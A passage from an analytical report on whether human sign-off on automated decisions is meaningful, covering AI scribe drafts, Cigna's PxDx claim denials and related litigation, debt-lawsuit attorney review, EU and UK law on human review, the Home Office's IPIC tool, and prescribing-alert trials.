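Preventing direct sending is the most common safeguard in these accounts, but the Groningen study didn't compare it with a version that allowed one-click sending. This safeguard probably stops some accidental sends, though it is unknown whether it makes anyone read more carefully.

Another approach is to highlight passages that may be wrong or incomplete. *CARE* (2026) tested such flags on AI summaries of medical documents with three clinician co-authors. The clinicians independently marked 52.2% of the omissions that the system flagged. Only 17.7% of the flags were correct according to the study's reference labels. The clinicians' own markings were no more accurate, but people are more likely to ignore warnings that are mostly wrong, as with prescribing alerts. Nobody scored the final edited summaries, so the study can't show whether the flags reduced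 errors.

UC Davis asked physicians to assess a sample of drafts from their own visits. The form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, but most physicians completed fewer than the 20 forms the project team requested, despite repeated reminders. A physician who overlooks an error when signing a draft may also overlook it on the form.

Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of notes that physicians leave unedited as an early sign that vigilance is changing. A rise could equally mean that the scribe has improved, but regular audits of the drafts can help distinguish the two explanations. If the drafts contain as many errors as before and more of them go unedited, physicians are probably checking less.

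The more direct test is for a second clinician to compare the draft, the signed version, and what was said in the visit, using one standard for both texts. The catch rate is then the share of the draft's errors that are gone from the signed note. Hospitals can save both versions, as UC Irvine did, but the test requires many notes. UC Davis found 19 drafts with serious errors in 356 assessments. If physicians had corrected 15 of those 19, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 92%.

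## Insurance claims and debt lawsuits signed in seconds

Doctors employed by American health insurers also approve what software produces, often a refusal to pay a claim. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A patient who suspects that no doctor reviewed the claim can sue, and the time the doctor spent on it then becomes evidence. Courts and regulators had already encountered the same problem in debt collection, where lawyers signed lawsuits that software and clerks had prepared.

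### How PxDx works

PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") is a claim review process at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, described it in a March 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum, based on internal documents and interviews with former Cigna staff.

Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it accepts each one. When a claim for a listed procedure comes in, software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one of those accepted. If it is, Cigna can pay automatically. If it isn't, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it in a batch to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. The medical director signs the whole batch electronically. The patient then gets a letter, signed by that doctor, saying that the service was not medically necessary.

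According to documents ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit fifty denials, or a fifth of a second each. Cigna disputes the average, and no court has yet tested any of these figures.

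Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D because his doctor suspected a deficiency. The test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found that the test was justified. A claim can fail PxDx's comparison of codes and still look reasonable to someone who opens the file, as this one did, but a single case can't establish how often PxDx is wrong.

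Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The company also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled.

### Why a real review would cost too much

Cigna's PxDx system made it profitable to refuse small claims. In an ordinary review, a nurse screens the claim and a medical director then examines it. Former executives said this can cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so paying for a cheap test cost less than refusing it. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, said that making doctors review each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more of them.

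Cigna had been paying for a test of the autonomic nervous system without review before it added the test to its PxDx list. According to a 2014 company presentation, the change would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denied claim. An ordinary review costs more than that, so if the law had required one for each claim, Cigna would have done better financially to keep paying.

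A rule that requires real review protects patients even when the reviewers are bad at finding mistakes, because it makes small denials cost more than they save. A short minimum review time wouldn't have this effect. If a doctor costs the insurer $200 an hour, thirty seconds of waiting adds $1.67 to the cost of a denial that saves $135.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it created the process to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. PxDx reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care, as Cigna pointed out, but a denied claim may still leave the patient with the bill.

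In its formal answer to the lawsuit that followed, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process both to pay for high-volume, low-cost services and to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. A procedure that compares two codes and sorts claims by the result is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, though PxDx is simple software by current standards. Cigna adopted it more than a decade before the article, and former employees say it checks claims against a list.

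Cigna gave its fullest account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case. Cigna argued that the process sends mismatched claims to medical directors "for their review and sign-off". It said the doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and may approve the denial if they agree with it. Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't offer another.

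This is hard to reconcile with Muney's statement to ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx denials, though he also defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny. But even on Cigna's account, the medical directors don't read the patient's medical record. They see much the same facts that the software has already compared. A doctor who studied those facts for a full minute would usually reach the same answer as the software, because anything that might justify an exception is in the medical record, which she doesn't have to open.

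### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Cigna policyholders sued in a federal court in California in July 2023, four months after the article appeared. On March 31, 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. He doesn't decide whether the claims are true, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains.

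Drozd dismissed the six named plaintiffs' claim for the unpaid benefits because none of them had pointed to the terms in their health plans that entitled them to the money. He let three of them continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duty under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans. The plaintiffs said their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. Drozd answered that the plan could not reasonably mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

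Two of the three plaintiffs may also sue under California's unfair competition law. They rely on an older state rule that only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny care as medically unnecessary. The third, Randall Rentsch, waited too long to bring this claim.

The average review time matters most in the passage on the California rule. Drozd wrote that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision themselves. He based this on the average alone, without evidence of what any doctor had looked at in a particular case.

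The other three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, could not sue over PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and that no such letters existed for these three, who had no evidence to the contrary. The letters recorded which claims had gone through the process, but Cigna kept that record and the patients had no independent way to check it.

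Under the existing schedule, the case goes to trial on November 30, 2027. By August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. That filing lists only two plaintiffs, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on October 30, 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million members. Under the timetable both sides proposed in August, Cigna would respond in January 2027. A similar suit, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share documents and witness interviews.

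### State laws that require an individual decision

Several states have since passed laws on the use of software in coverage decisions. California's Senate Bill 1120, signed in 2024, added to the section of the health code that the Kisting-Leung plaintiffs rely on. Arizona's House Bill 2175 began as a ban on using AI to deny claims, but legislators replaced the ban with a duty on the medical director.

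| Law | In force since | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | A licensed professional decides medical necessity "by reviewing and considering" the provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated decision system may not make an adverse decision, "wholly or partly" |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" health care services |
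| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | An AI-based algorithm may not be "the sole basis" for denying care as medically unnecessary |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director individually reviews each medical-necessity denial and must "exercise independent medical judgment" |

Of these requirements, Nebraska's is probably the easiest for an insurer to satisfy with just a signature. An insurer could argue that once a doctor has signed, the algorithm is no longer the sole basis for the denial, even if the doctor did nothing more than click. Courts may not accept this, since Drozd rejected a similar argument about the wording of a health plan.

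California's law is stricter because it lists what the reviewer has to consider. A doctor who sees only a procedure code and a diagnosis code has not considered the patient's history. However, the law requires the history only "as applicable", and an insurer might claim that it doesn't apply to a routine blood test. The law also covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so it would still apply to PxDx even if an insurer denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

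Arizona's law rules out batch signing most directly, because it requires an individual review and doesn't let the medical director rely solely on a recommendation, whether it comes from a language model, a list of codes or a nurse.

Texas restricts the software instead of the reviewer. A system may not make even part of an adverse decision, even if a doctor reads the claim carefully. But the word "make" is open to dispute. An insurer could argue that its software only selects claims for review and that the doctor makes the whole decision.

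None of the five laws sets a minimum review time or requires the insurer to prove that a doctor examined a particular claim, for example by recording which documents the doctor opened. They rely on general supervision instead. California lets regulators inspect the software, Texas lets its insurance commissioner audit an insurer's use of automated systems, and Maryland requires insurers to report whether they used AI in adverse decisions. An inspector who finds a doctor's signature on every denial could not tell from the signatures whether the doctor had reviewed the claims.

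State laws also have limited reach. ERISA overrides many state rules on employee benefits but makes an exception for laws that regulate insurance. Drozd found that California's older rule falls within this exception. The rule changes what insurers may sell, because Californians can no longer accept automated denials in return for a lower premium. But many large employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire a company such as Cigna only to administer the plan. States generally can't apply their insurance laws to such plans, which cover most American workers with health benefits from an employer. For these workers, their plan's promises about medical review may matter more than any of these laws.

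### Lawyers who sign debt lawsuits

American debt collectors also needed a professional's signature on large numbers of similar documents. A company that buys unpaid credit card debts may hold hundreds of thousands of accounts and hire a law firm to sue over them. Software uses the buyer's data to fill in each complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. Clerks check the complaint, and a lawyer signs it.

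The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act prohibits collectors from falsely implying that a communication comes from an attorney. Courts have read this as requiring *meaningful attorney involvement*. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a federal appeals court held that a lawyer had broken the law by letting a collection agency print his signature on mass letters about debtors whose files he had never reviewed. A lawyer's signature implies that the lawyer has considered the case and thinks it worth pursuing, which may frighten people into paying.

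*Bock v. Pressler & Pressler* applied this idea to a debt lawsuit. Pressler & Pressler, a New Jersey law firm, had sued Daniel Bock after one of its lawyers spent about four seconds approving the complaint, on a day when he went through hundreds of others. The firm pointed to earlier checks by its software and staff, but a federal judge ruled against it in 2014. In his view, a lawyer who signs a complaint must have drafted or carefully reviewed it and made a reasonable inquiry into whether the facts and the law support it, and other people's checks cannot replace the lawyer's own.

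In 2016 the appeals court set the ruling aside without deciding whether four seconds was enough. The Supreme Court had just tightened the rules on what harm a person must suffer before suing in federal court, and the lower court had not considered whether Bock met them. In 2017 the lower court found that he did. *Bock* is therefore a trial judge's view of four-second review, which the appeals court has not endorsed.

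The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, accused two law firms of filing debt lawsuits with little attorney review. It alleged that one attorney at Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, in Georgia, had signed over 130,000 lawsuits in two years. Working full time on nothing else, he would have had less than two minutes for each. The bureau also found that Pressler & Pressler had filed more than 500,000 suits between 2009 and 2014, and that its attorneys generally spent less than a few minutes on a case and sometimes less than 30 seconds. Hanna settled in December 2015 and Pressler in April 2016, so these figures were never tested at trial.

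The settlements did not tell the attorneys how long to spend. They specified what the firms must have, and what attorneys must review, before suing:

- original account records from the lender that show the consumer's name, the last four digits of the account number and the amount claimed
- for a debt that has changed hands, a list of its successive owners and the documents for each sale
- a signed agreement, or a record of a purchase or payment, that shows the consumer opened or used the account

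Each of these documents guards against a particular mistake, such as suing the wrong person or suing for a debt that the client doesn't own. A second lawyer can later check whether the file contains the documents and whether they support the claim, so this requirement is much easier to audit than a minimum review time. However, a firm could still keep all the right documents on file without anyone reading them.

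In 2019 the bureau proposed a general rule protecting attorneys from liability if they personally drafted or reviewed a court filing and personally reviewed the information supporting it. The proposal set no minimum review time either, and the bureau left the attorney protection out of its final rule in 2020.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also lost a case in 2018, when a federal judge in Ohio ruled for the law firm Weltman, Weinberg & Reis. The firm had sent demand letters on its letterhead, although no attorney reviewed most of them individually. The judge found that its attorneys had been meaningfully involved in the collection process as a whole. The ruling helps any organisation that argues, as Cigna does, that experts who took care over the rules don't need to take the same care over every item. That argument is stronger for a letter asking for money than for a lawsuit, where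 court rules make the person who signs responsible for that particular filing. It is weaker still where a law or contract promises that a doctor will decide the individual case.

### What average seconds prove

At 240 words a minute, a person reads about five words in 1.2 seconds and sixteen in four seconds. Nobody can read a patient's record or a legal complaint in that time. A very short time on an individual item is therefore strong evidence that the person who signed did not read the document during that time.

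An average review time is weaker evidence about any single item than a time measured for that item. The four seconds in *Bock* were spent on the complaint against Bock, whereas the 1.2 seconds at Cigna is an average over 300,000 claims. A doctor could produce the same average by spending two minutes on one claim in every hundred and no time on the other ninety-nine, so a patient can't tell from the average whether her claim was reviewed.

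But an average does limit how many items can have had a proper review. Suppose a proper review takes at least T seconds, and the average time over all items is A. If a share p of the items got a proper review, those items alone contribute at least p × T to the average, so

p ≤ A / T.

Because reviews averaged 1.2 seconds, at most 4% of claims can have had a review of 30 seconds or more, and at most 1% a review of two minutes or more. This helps a class of 3 million much more than a single patient, because it shows that almost nobody in the class can have had a review that long.

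The number of denials implies a similar limit without relying on the disputed 1.2-second figure. According to ProPublica, one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had done nothing but PxDx denials for eight hours on each of the 41 weekdays in those months, she would have had just under ten seconds per claim. In that time, she could have spent thirty seconds each on at most a third of the claims, or two minutes each on at most 8%. To reject this limit, Cigna would have to dispute the number of denials, and it did not respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

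The result depends on T, however, which depends on what the reviewer has to look at. If the doctor only has to confirm that two codes don't match, a second or two may be enough, and an average of 1.2 seconds is not clearly suspicious. If she has to consider the patient's history, that average is impossible. The two sides in Kisting-Leung disagree about the number of seconds and, more importantly, about what the promised review had to include. A court has to settle the second question before the review time can prove much.

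A long review time, by contrast, is weak evidence that someone read the claim, because the claim may have been open while the reviewer did something else. When claims are reviewed in a batch, the time per claim is only an average, so it doesn't show how long the reviewer spent on any one of them.

Short review times can also have an innocent explanation. If a lawyer studied a file on Monday and approved the complaint with one click on Tuesday, the log would show a review of a second or two. The firm could defend her by showing when she had opened the file. This explanation doesn't work at Cigna's volumes, because even a doctor who spent all their working time on claims would have at most ten seconds for each.

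The share of the software's proposed denials that medical directors refused to sign would be better evidence. ProPublica could not establish how many claims in the system were approved. If doctors regularly approved claims that the software had marked for denial, Cigna's account of their role would be much more believable. If they almost never did, outside doctors could check whether the list was simply accurate by reading the patients' files for a random sample of denied claims and deciding each claim afresh.

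## European and British rules on meaningful human review

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly every organisation that handles personal data, whereas the American coverage laws each govern one industry in one state. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, whether a decision is lawful can depend on the quality of its human review. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and contest the result themselves.

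The EU's data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having an employee press "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies whatever the software proposes, the decision still counts as solely automated. A decision with only click-through approval can therefore be unlawful, and fines for breaching Article 22 can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

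### The Uber and Ola rulings

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to two ride-hailing companies. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud that its software had flagged. It said employees in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and in 2021 a lower court had accepted that people made the decisions. The appeal court disagreed because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge these employees had, and the drivers hadn't been able to give their side. The court concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, so the drivers were entitled to an explanation of how the system had reached its decisions.

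In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain how it used fraud scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about allocating work.

In the Uber ruling, the court wanted evidence of who the reviewers were and what they had contributed, which a log showing only a name and a click would not have provided. The ruling did not depend on how many seconds a review took.

Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to an earlier step. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use to decide on loans. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The agency can't avoid Article 22 by pointing to the bank's loan officer if the officer nearly always follows the score.

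### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also regulates how companies design their systems. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and migration. Companies must build these systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the system's output in any particular case. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

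Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, because they can know about it and still show it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. It is easier to check whether reviewers can override an output, but a working "reject" button is of little use if managers discourage them from pressing it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act strictly requires item-by-item decisions in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule sets no minimum review time. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

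These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

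### British law since 2025

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. These define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations can automate significant decisions more freely than before, as long as they inform people, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. A stricter rule remains for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records.

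A sham review may therefore have milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. But an organisation that wrongly thinks its review is meaningful will probably break the law by failing to offer people these safeguards.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, says in its *Guidance on AI and data protection* that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The guidance predates the 2025 Act, but the Act's definition also depends on whether the review was genuine.

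### What regulators say about time, workload and records

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, gives the fullest advice in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS does not present the paper as an interpretation of the law. It asks organisations to give reviewers enough time, which depends on the task. For example, confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence.

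On workload, the paper describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three categories to decide how much help each would get. Advisers could override the category, but they had too many cases and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax and welfare records to find overpayments, many employees processed debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Reviewers in both cases had the formal power that a rule like Article 14 requires.

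The EDPS also recommends external audits of how much staff rely on a system. One such audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The paper says this raises questions about the officers' independence, but it doesn't set an acceptable rate. The figure alone doesn't show whether anyone checked the recommendations, and the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts has the same limitation.

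The Dutch data protection authority consulted on its guidance on meaningful human intervention in March 2025. The authority says that the intervention must not be merely symbolic, and warns that time pressure or an unclear interface can affect the outcome. It expects the organisation to get these conditions right and does not prescribe a review time.

The ICO's audit toolkit is the most specific about records. According to its *Human review* page, organisations should log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons, as well as reviewers' decisions and the considerations behind them. They should also give reviewers a "manageable caseload" and "appropriate time". When they test an AI system, they should set target accuracy rates and an acceptable tolerance for errors. The page doesn't recommend a similar target for the share of errors that reviewers catch.

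However, the toolkit does suggest "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. This is close to a test with seeded errors and would measure what reviewers catch. The EDPS recommends a similar method from airport security, where software inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable intervals and tells screeners at once whether they spotted them.

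Neither the EDPS's advice on review time and audits nor the ICO's toolkit specifies a number of minutes or a required override rate. A single number of minutes would be too long for some items and too short for others. A required override rate would be worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct items. But "appropriate time" is hard for an inspector to enforce, because a company that allows ten seconds per item can call that appropriate. Regulators could instead require each organisation to time a proper check of its own items and show that its staffing allows for it.

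### How IPIC works

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The tool applies "business rules", sets of conditions that include or exclude cases, to the ministry's records and gives caseworkers a prioritised list with a recommended next action for each case. The caseworker accepts the recommendation if the action is appropriate and rejects it if not.

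Privacy International, a London campaign group, obtained training materials for the tool after a year of freedom-of-information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that this design, combined with heavy targets and backlogs, could lead officials to rubber-stamp recommendations. The Guardian's *AI tool could influence Home Office immigration decisions, critics say* (2024) reports the same concern and adds that the tool proposes enforcement action against children as well as adults.

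The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), which ruled on how much of the material the Home Office could keep secret, records the ministry's reply. The ministry said that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool and only recommends which case a caseworker should look at next. It said that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and encourages staff to reject those they think inappropriate. Accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger the action, because someone still has to enter it in the main casework system. The ministry also said that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant.

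The regulator accepted this account. But its task was to decide whether the Home Office could withhold information, and it did not test how carefully caseworkers review recommendations.

The reply, as quoted in the ruling, doesn't mention the difference in explanations, so it leaves Privacy International's account of the documents undisputed. But the two sides disagree about what the tool covers. Privacy International says the training materials mention bail conditions and deportations, while the Home Office says IPIC doesn't recommend whether to grant bail or on what conditions. Both could be right if the tool suggests reviewing a person's bail without suggesting the outcome.

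Officials have no acceptance targets, but if managers count how many cases each official handles, officials still have a reason to accept, because accepting is faster. The ministry also checks a random sample of data from IPIC's features or rules each year. As the ministry describes them, these checks cover the software and its data, so they would not detect an official who accepts everything.

The extra step in the casework system is a better argument because it gives someone a second chance to stop a mistake and adds work to acceptance as well. If the same official does both steps, accepting may take longer overall than rejecting. But if the second step is copying the accepted action from one screen to another, it is unlikely to catch a mistake the first step missed.

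In August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool. According to Computer Weekly, it said in its submission that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The ICO does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. Neither side has said how often caseworkers accept the tools' recommendations or catch their errors, so the effect of the design on their decisions is unknown.

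### How unequal effort favours approval

Suppose a caseworker suspects a recommendation is wrong but isn't sure, and rejecting it requires a written explanation that takes two minutes. If she would spend up to 20 minutes to prevent an action she knew was wrong, the explanation is worth writing once she thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a mistake (2 ÷ 20). On a busy day she might spend only four minutes, which raises the threshold to 50%. This calculation leaves out the harm of dropping a justified case, which would raise both percentages.

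She is equally good at noticing problems on both days, but on the busy day she lets more of them through. In a system that is usually right, this probably adds to the low-prevalence effect.

Explaining a rejection in writing also exposes a reviewer to criticism from managers, especially if the software later turns out to have been right, while accepting an output without explanation gives them nothing to criticise. The European Data Protection Supervisor lists fear of such consequences among the reasons people don't override systems.

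Unequal effort also leaves gaps in the records. The file gives a reason when a caseworker rejects an IPIC recommendation for enforcement but not when she accepts one, even though acceptance is the decision that can harm the person. If the recommendation was wrong, an auditor or the person's lawyer has no recorded reasoning to examine.

The Home Office might reasonably say that explanations are most useful for rejections because they show what is wrong with the rules. Similarly, the ICO specifically asks in its toolkit for reasons when a reviewer overrides an AI system, and the EDPS says operators may need to explain a rejection. An organisation that adopted only these parts would repeat IPIC's imbalance, with reviewers explaining rejections but not acceptances. The ICO also asks for a log of the considerations behind reviewers' decisions, which could correct this if organisations include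 acceptances.

### Three ways to even out the effort

An example makes it easier to compare how much time the possible remedies take. Suppose a caseworker has six hours a day, a proper check takes three minutes and an explanation takes two. These figures are invented, as Privacy International doesn't say how long IPIC's explanations have to be. The table shows how many recommendations she can handle if she rejects 5% or 20% of them.

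| When she must explain | Handled per day at 5% rejected | Handled per day at 20% rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections only | 116 | 106 |
| Never | 120 | 120 |
| Every decision | 72 | 72 |
| A random 10% of all decisions | 112 | 112 |

When caseworkers must explain only their rejections, one who finds many problems looks about 9% less productive than a colleague who finds few. The other three rules remove this penalty.

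The easiest remedy is to drop explanations altogether, but then the Home Office would no longer learn why caseworkers reject its recommendations, and it would fall short of the ICO's toolkit. Officials would also have no more reason than before to open a file, since accepting without reading takes a few seconds and a proper check takes three minutes. That difference is larger than the two minutes an explanation takes, and it would remain even if accepting and rejecting required the same paperwork.

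If caseworkers had to explain every decision, the ministry would have a reason on file for each person it acts against. In the example, though, this reduces the number of cases by about 40%. If the workload stays the same, caseworkers will be tempted to rush the check or paste "recommendation appropriate" into every file. Trials of written reasons in electronic prescribing give some evidence of how often people respond this way.

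A random sample requires far fewer explanations, about 11 a day. The software should choose the sample only after the caseworker has recorded her decision, because otherwise she could read the selected files carefully and click through the rest. It should also ask for an explanation whichever way she decided, so that she can't avoid one by changing her answer. A caseworker who hasn't read a selected file would have to go back to it or invent a reason, and a second person with the same file could often tell if the reason was invented.

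The EDPS points out that any partial review, including sampling, can miss errors in the cases left out. Sampling would also leave nine in ten people with no explanation on file, and the ministry would lose most of the reasons for rejections that it now collects.

A combination would probably work better than any of these rules alone. The caseworker could choose a ground for every decision from a short list and write an explanation for the random tenth. The ground might be a pending appeal or an outdated address for a rejection, or the record she checked for an acceptance. Choosing one takes a few seconds and would give every entry in the ICO's override log a basic reason. People can also click through a list without thinking, so the written explanations and occasional seeded errors would still be needed to check whether the grounds are true.

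For the most serious actions, such as deportation, the Home Office should require officials to explain in writing every AI recommendation they accept. This would slow the work, but approving a deportation would no longer be easier than stopping one.

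## Required responses and written reasons in electronic prescribing

Hospitals know more than most organisations about how people behave when software requires them to respond. Many doctors order drugs on a computer, and the software checks each order against rules, such as a list of drugs that are dangerous together. Some warnings only appear on the screen, while others require the doctor to respond or to give a reason for going ahead. A *hard stop* blocks the order. A hospital can show one version of a warning to some doctors and another version to the rest, so researchers have compared these designs in randomised trials.

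The warnings in these trials come from fixed rules rather than generative AI, and they concern the doctor's own order. A doctor who clicks through a warning without reading it therefore ignores the software, whereas an accounts clerk who clicks through a proposed payment does what the software suggests. In prescribing studies, a doctor "overrides" a warning when she goes ahead despite it, so a very high override rate suggests that doctors have stopped reading the warnings. When people review AI output, a very low override rate suggests that they have stopped reading.

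### A block that stopped too much

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. In August 2006 Brian Strom and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began testing what they called a "nearly hard stop" on this pair of drugs. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the block or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened.

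An alert counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of 194 alerts in the group with the block, compared with 13.5% of 148 in the other group. Some clinicians who went ahead despite the block will have been right, because prescribing both drugs can be justified, for example in people with HIV. About 300 patients a year at Penn's hospitals receive both.

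The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the group with the block had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though Penn Medicine says they harmed nobody. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

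The measure of success couldn't reveal this problem. A case counted as a success even if the doctor gave up on a drug that her patient needed, or reordered it after eleven minutes. In the control group, a case counted as a failure even if a pharmacist persuaded the doctor to change the order after fifteen minutes.

At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders even without the block, so the block stopped about 85 more. If the four delays were the only mistakes among those 85, the block prevented about 20 risky combinations for each delayed treatment. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how urgently the four patients needed their drugs and whether the other 81 decisions were right, which nobody can tell from a ten-minute count.

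### A response that changed nothing

*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested a milder requirement. The trial ran from August 2006 to December 2007 and concerned prescribing warfarin together with NSAIDs, a group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen and, like warfarin, makes bleeding more likely. As in the other trial, clinicians were divided at random into two groups, this time 1,963 of them. One group saw a custom alert that they had to respond to, and the other saw the standard commercial alert, which they could ignore.

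Clinicians who had to respond dropped the drug after 114 of 464 alerts (25%), compared with 154 of 560 (28%) for those with the passive alert. The required response therefore did no better, and a large benefit is unlikely. The 95% interval for the odds ratio of inappropriate ordering runs from 0.69 to 2.16, which means the requirement could have raised the share of dropped orders from 28% to about 35% or lowered it to about 15%.

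The inconvenient requirement worked and the easy one didn't, but inconvenience may not be the reason, because the trials differed in other ways. Strom regards warfarin with the antibiotic as one of very few drug interactions proven to matter, and doctors may have taken that warning more seriously. The control groups also had different safeguards. Still, both trials involved a similar number of clinicians, and neither provides evidence that a click alone changes prescribing.

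*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies of alerts, almost all of which reported better prescribing. But comparing an alert with no alert measures the value of the information and the interruption together. Strom and colleagues gave both groups the information, so their trial isolates the effect of having to respond. The review also includes a second case of harm, in which surgical wound infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery.

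### Justifications in the patient's record

Antibiotics don't cure colds or other viral infections, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. *Effect of behavioral interventions on inappropriate antibiotic prescribing among primary care practices* (Meeker, Linder and Fox, 2016) tested three ways to reduce this prescribing over 18 months with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles.

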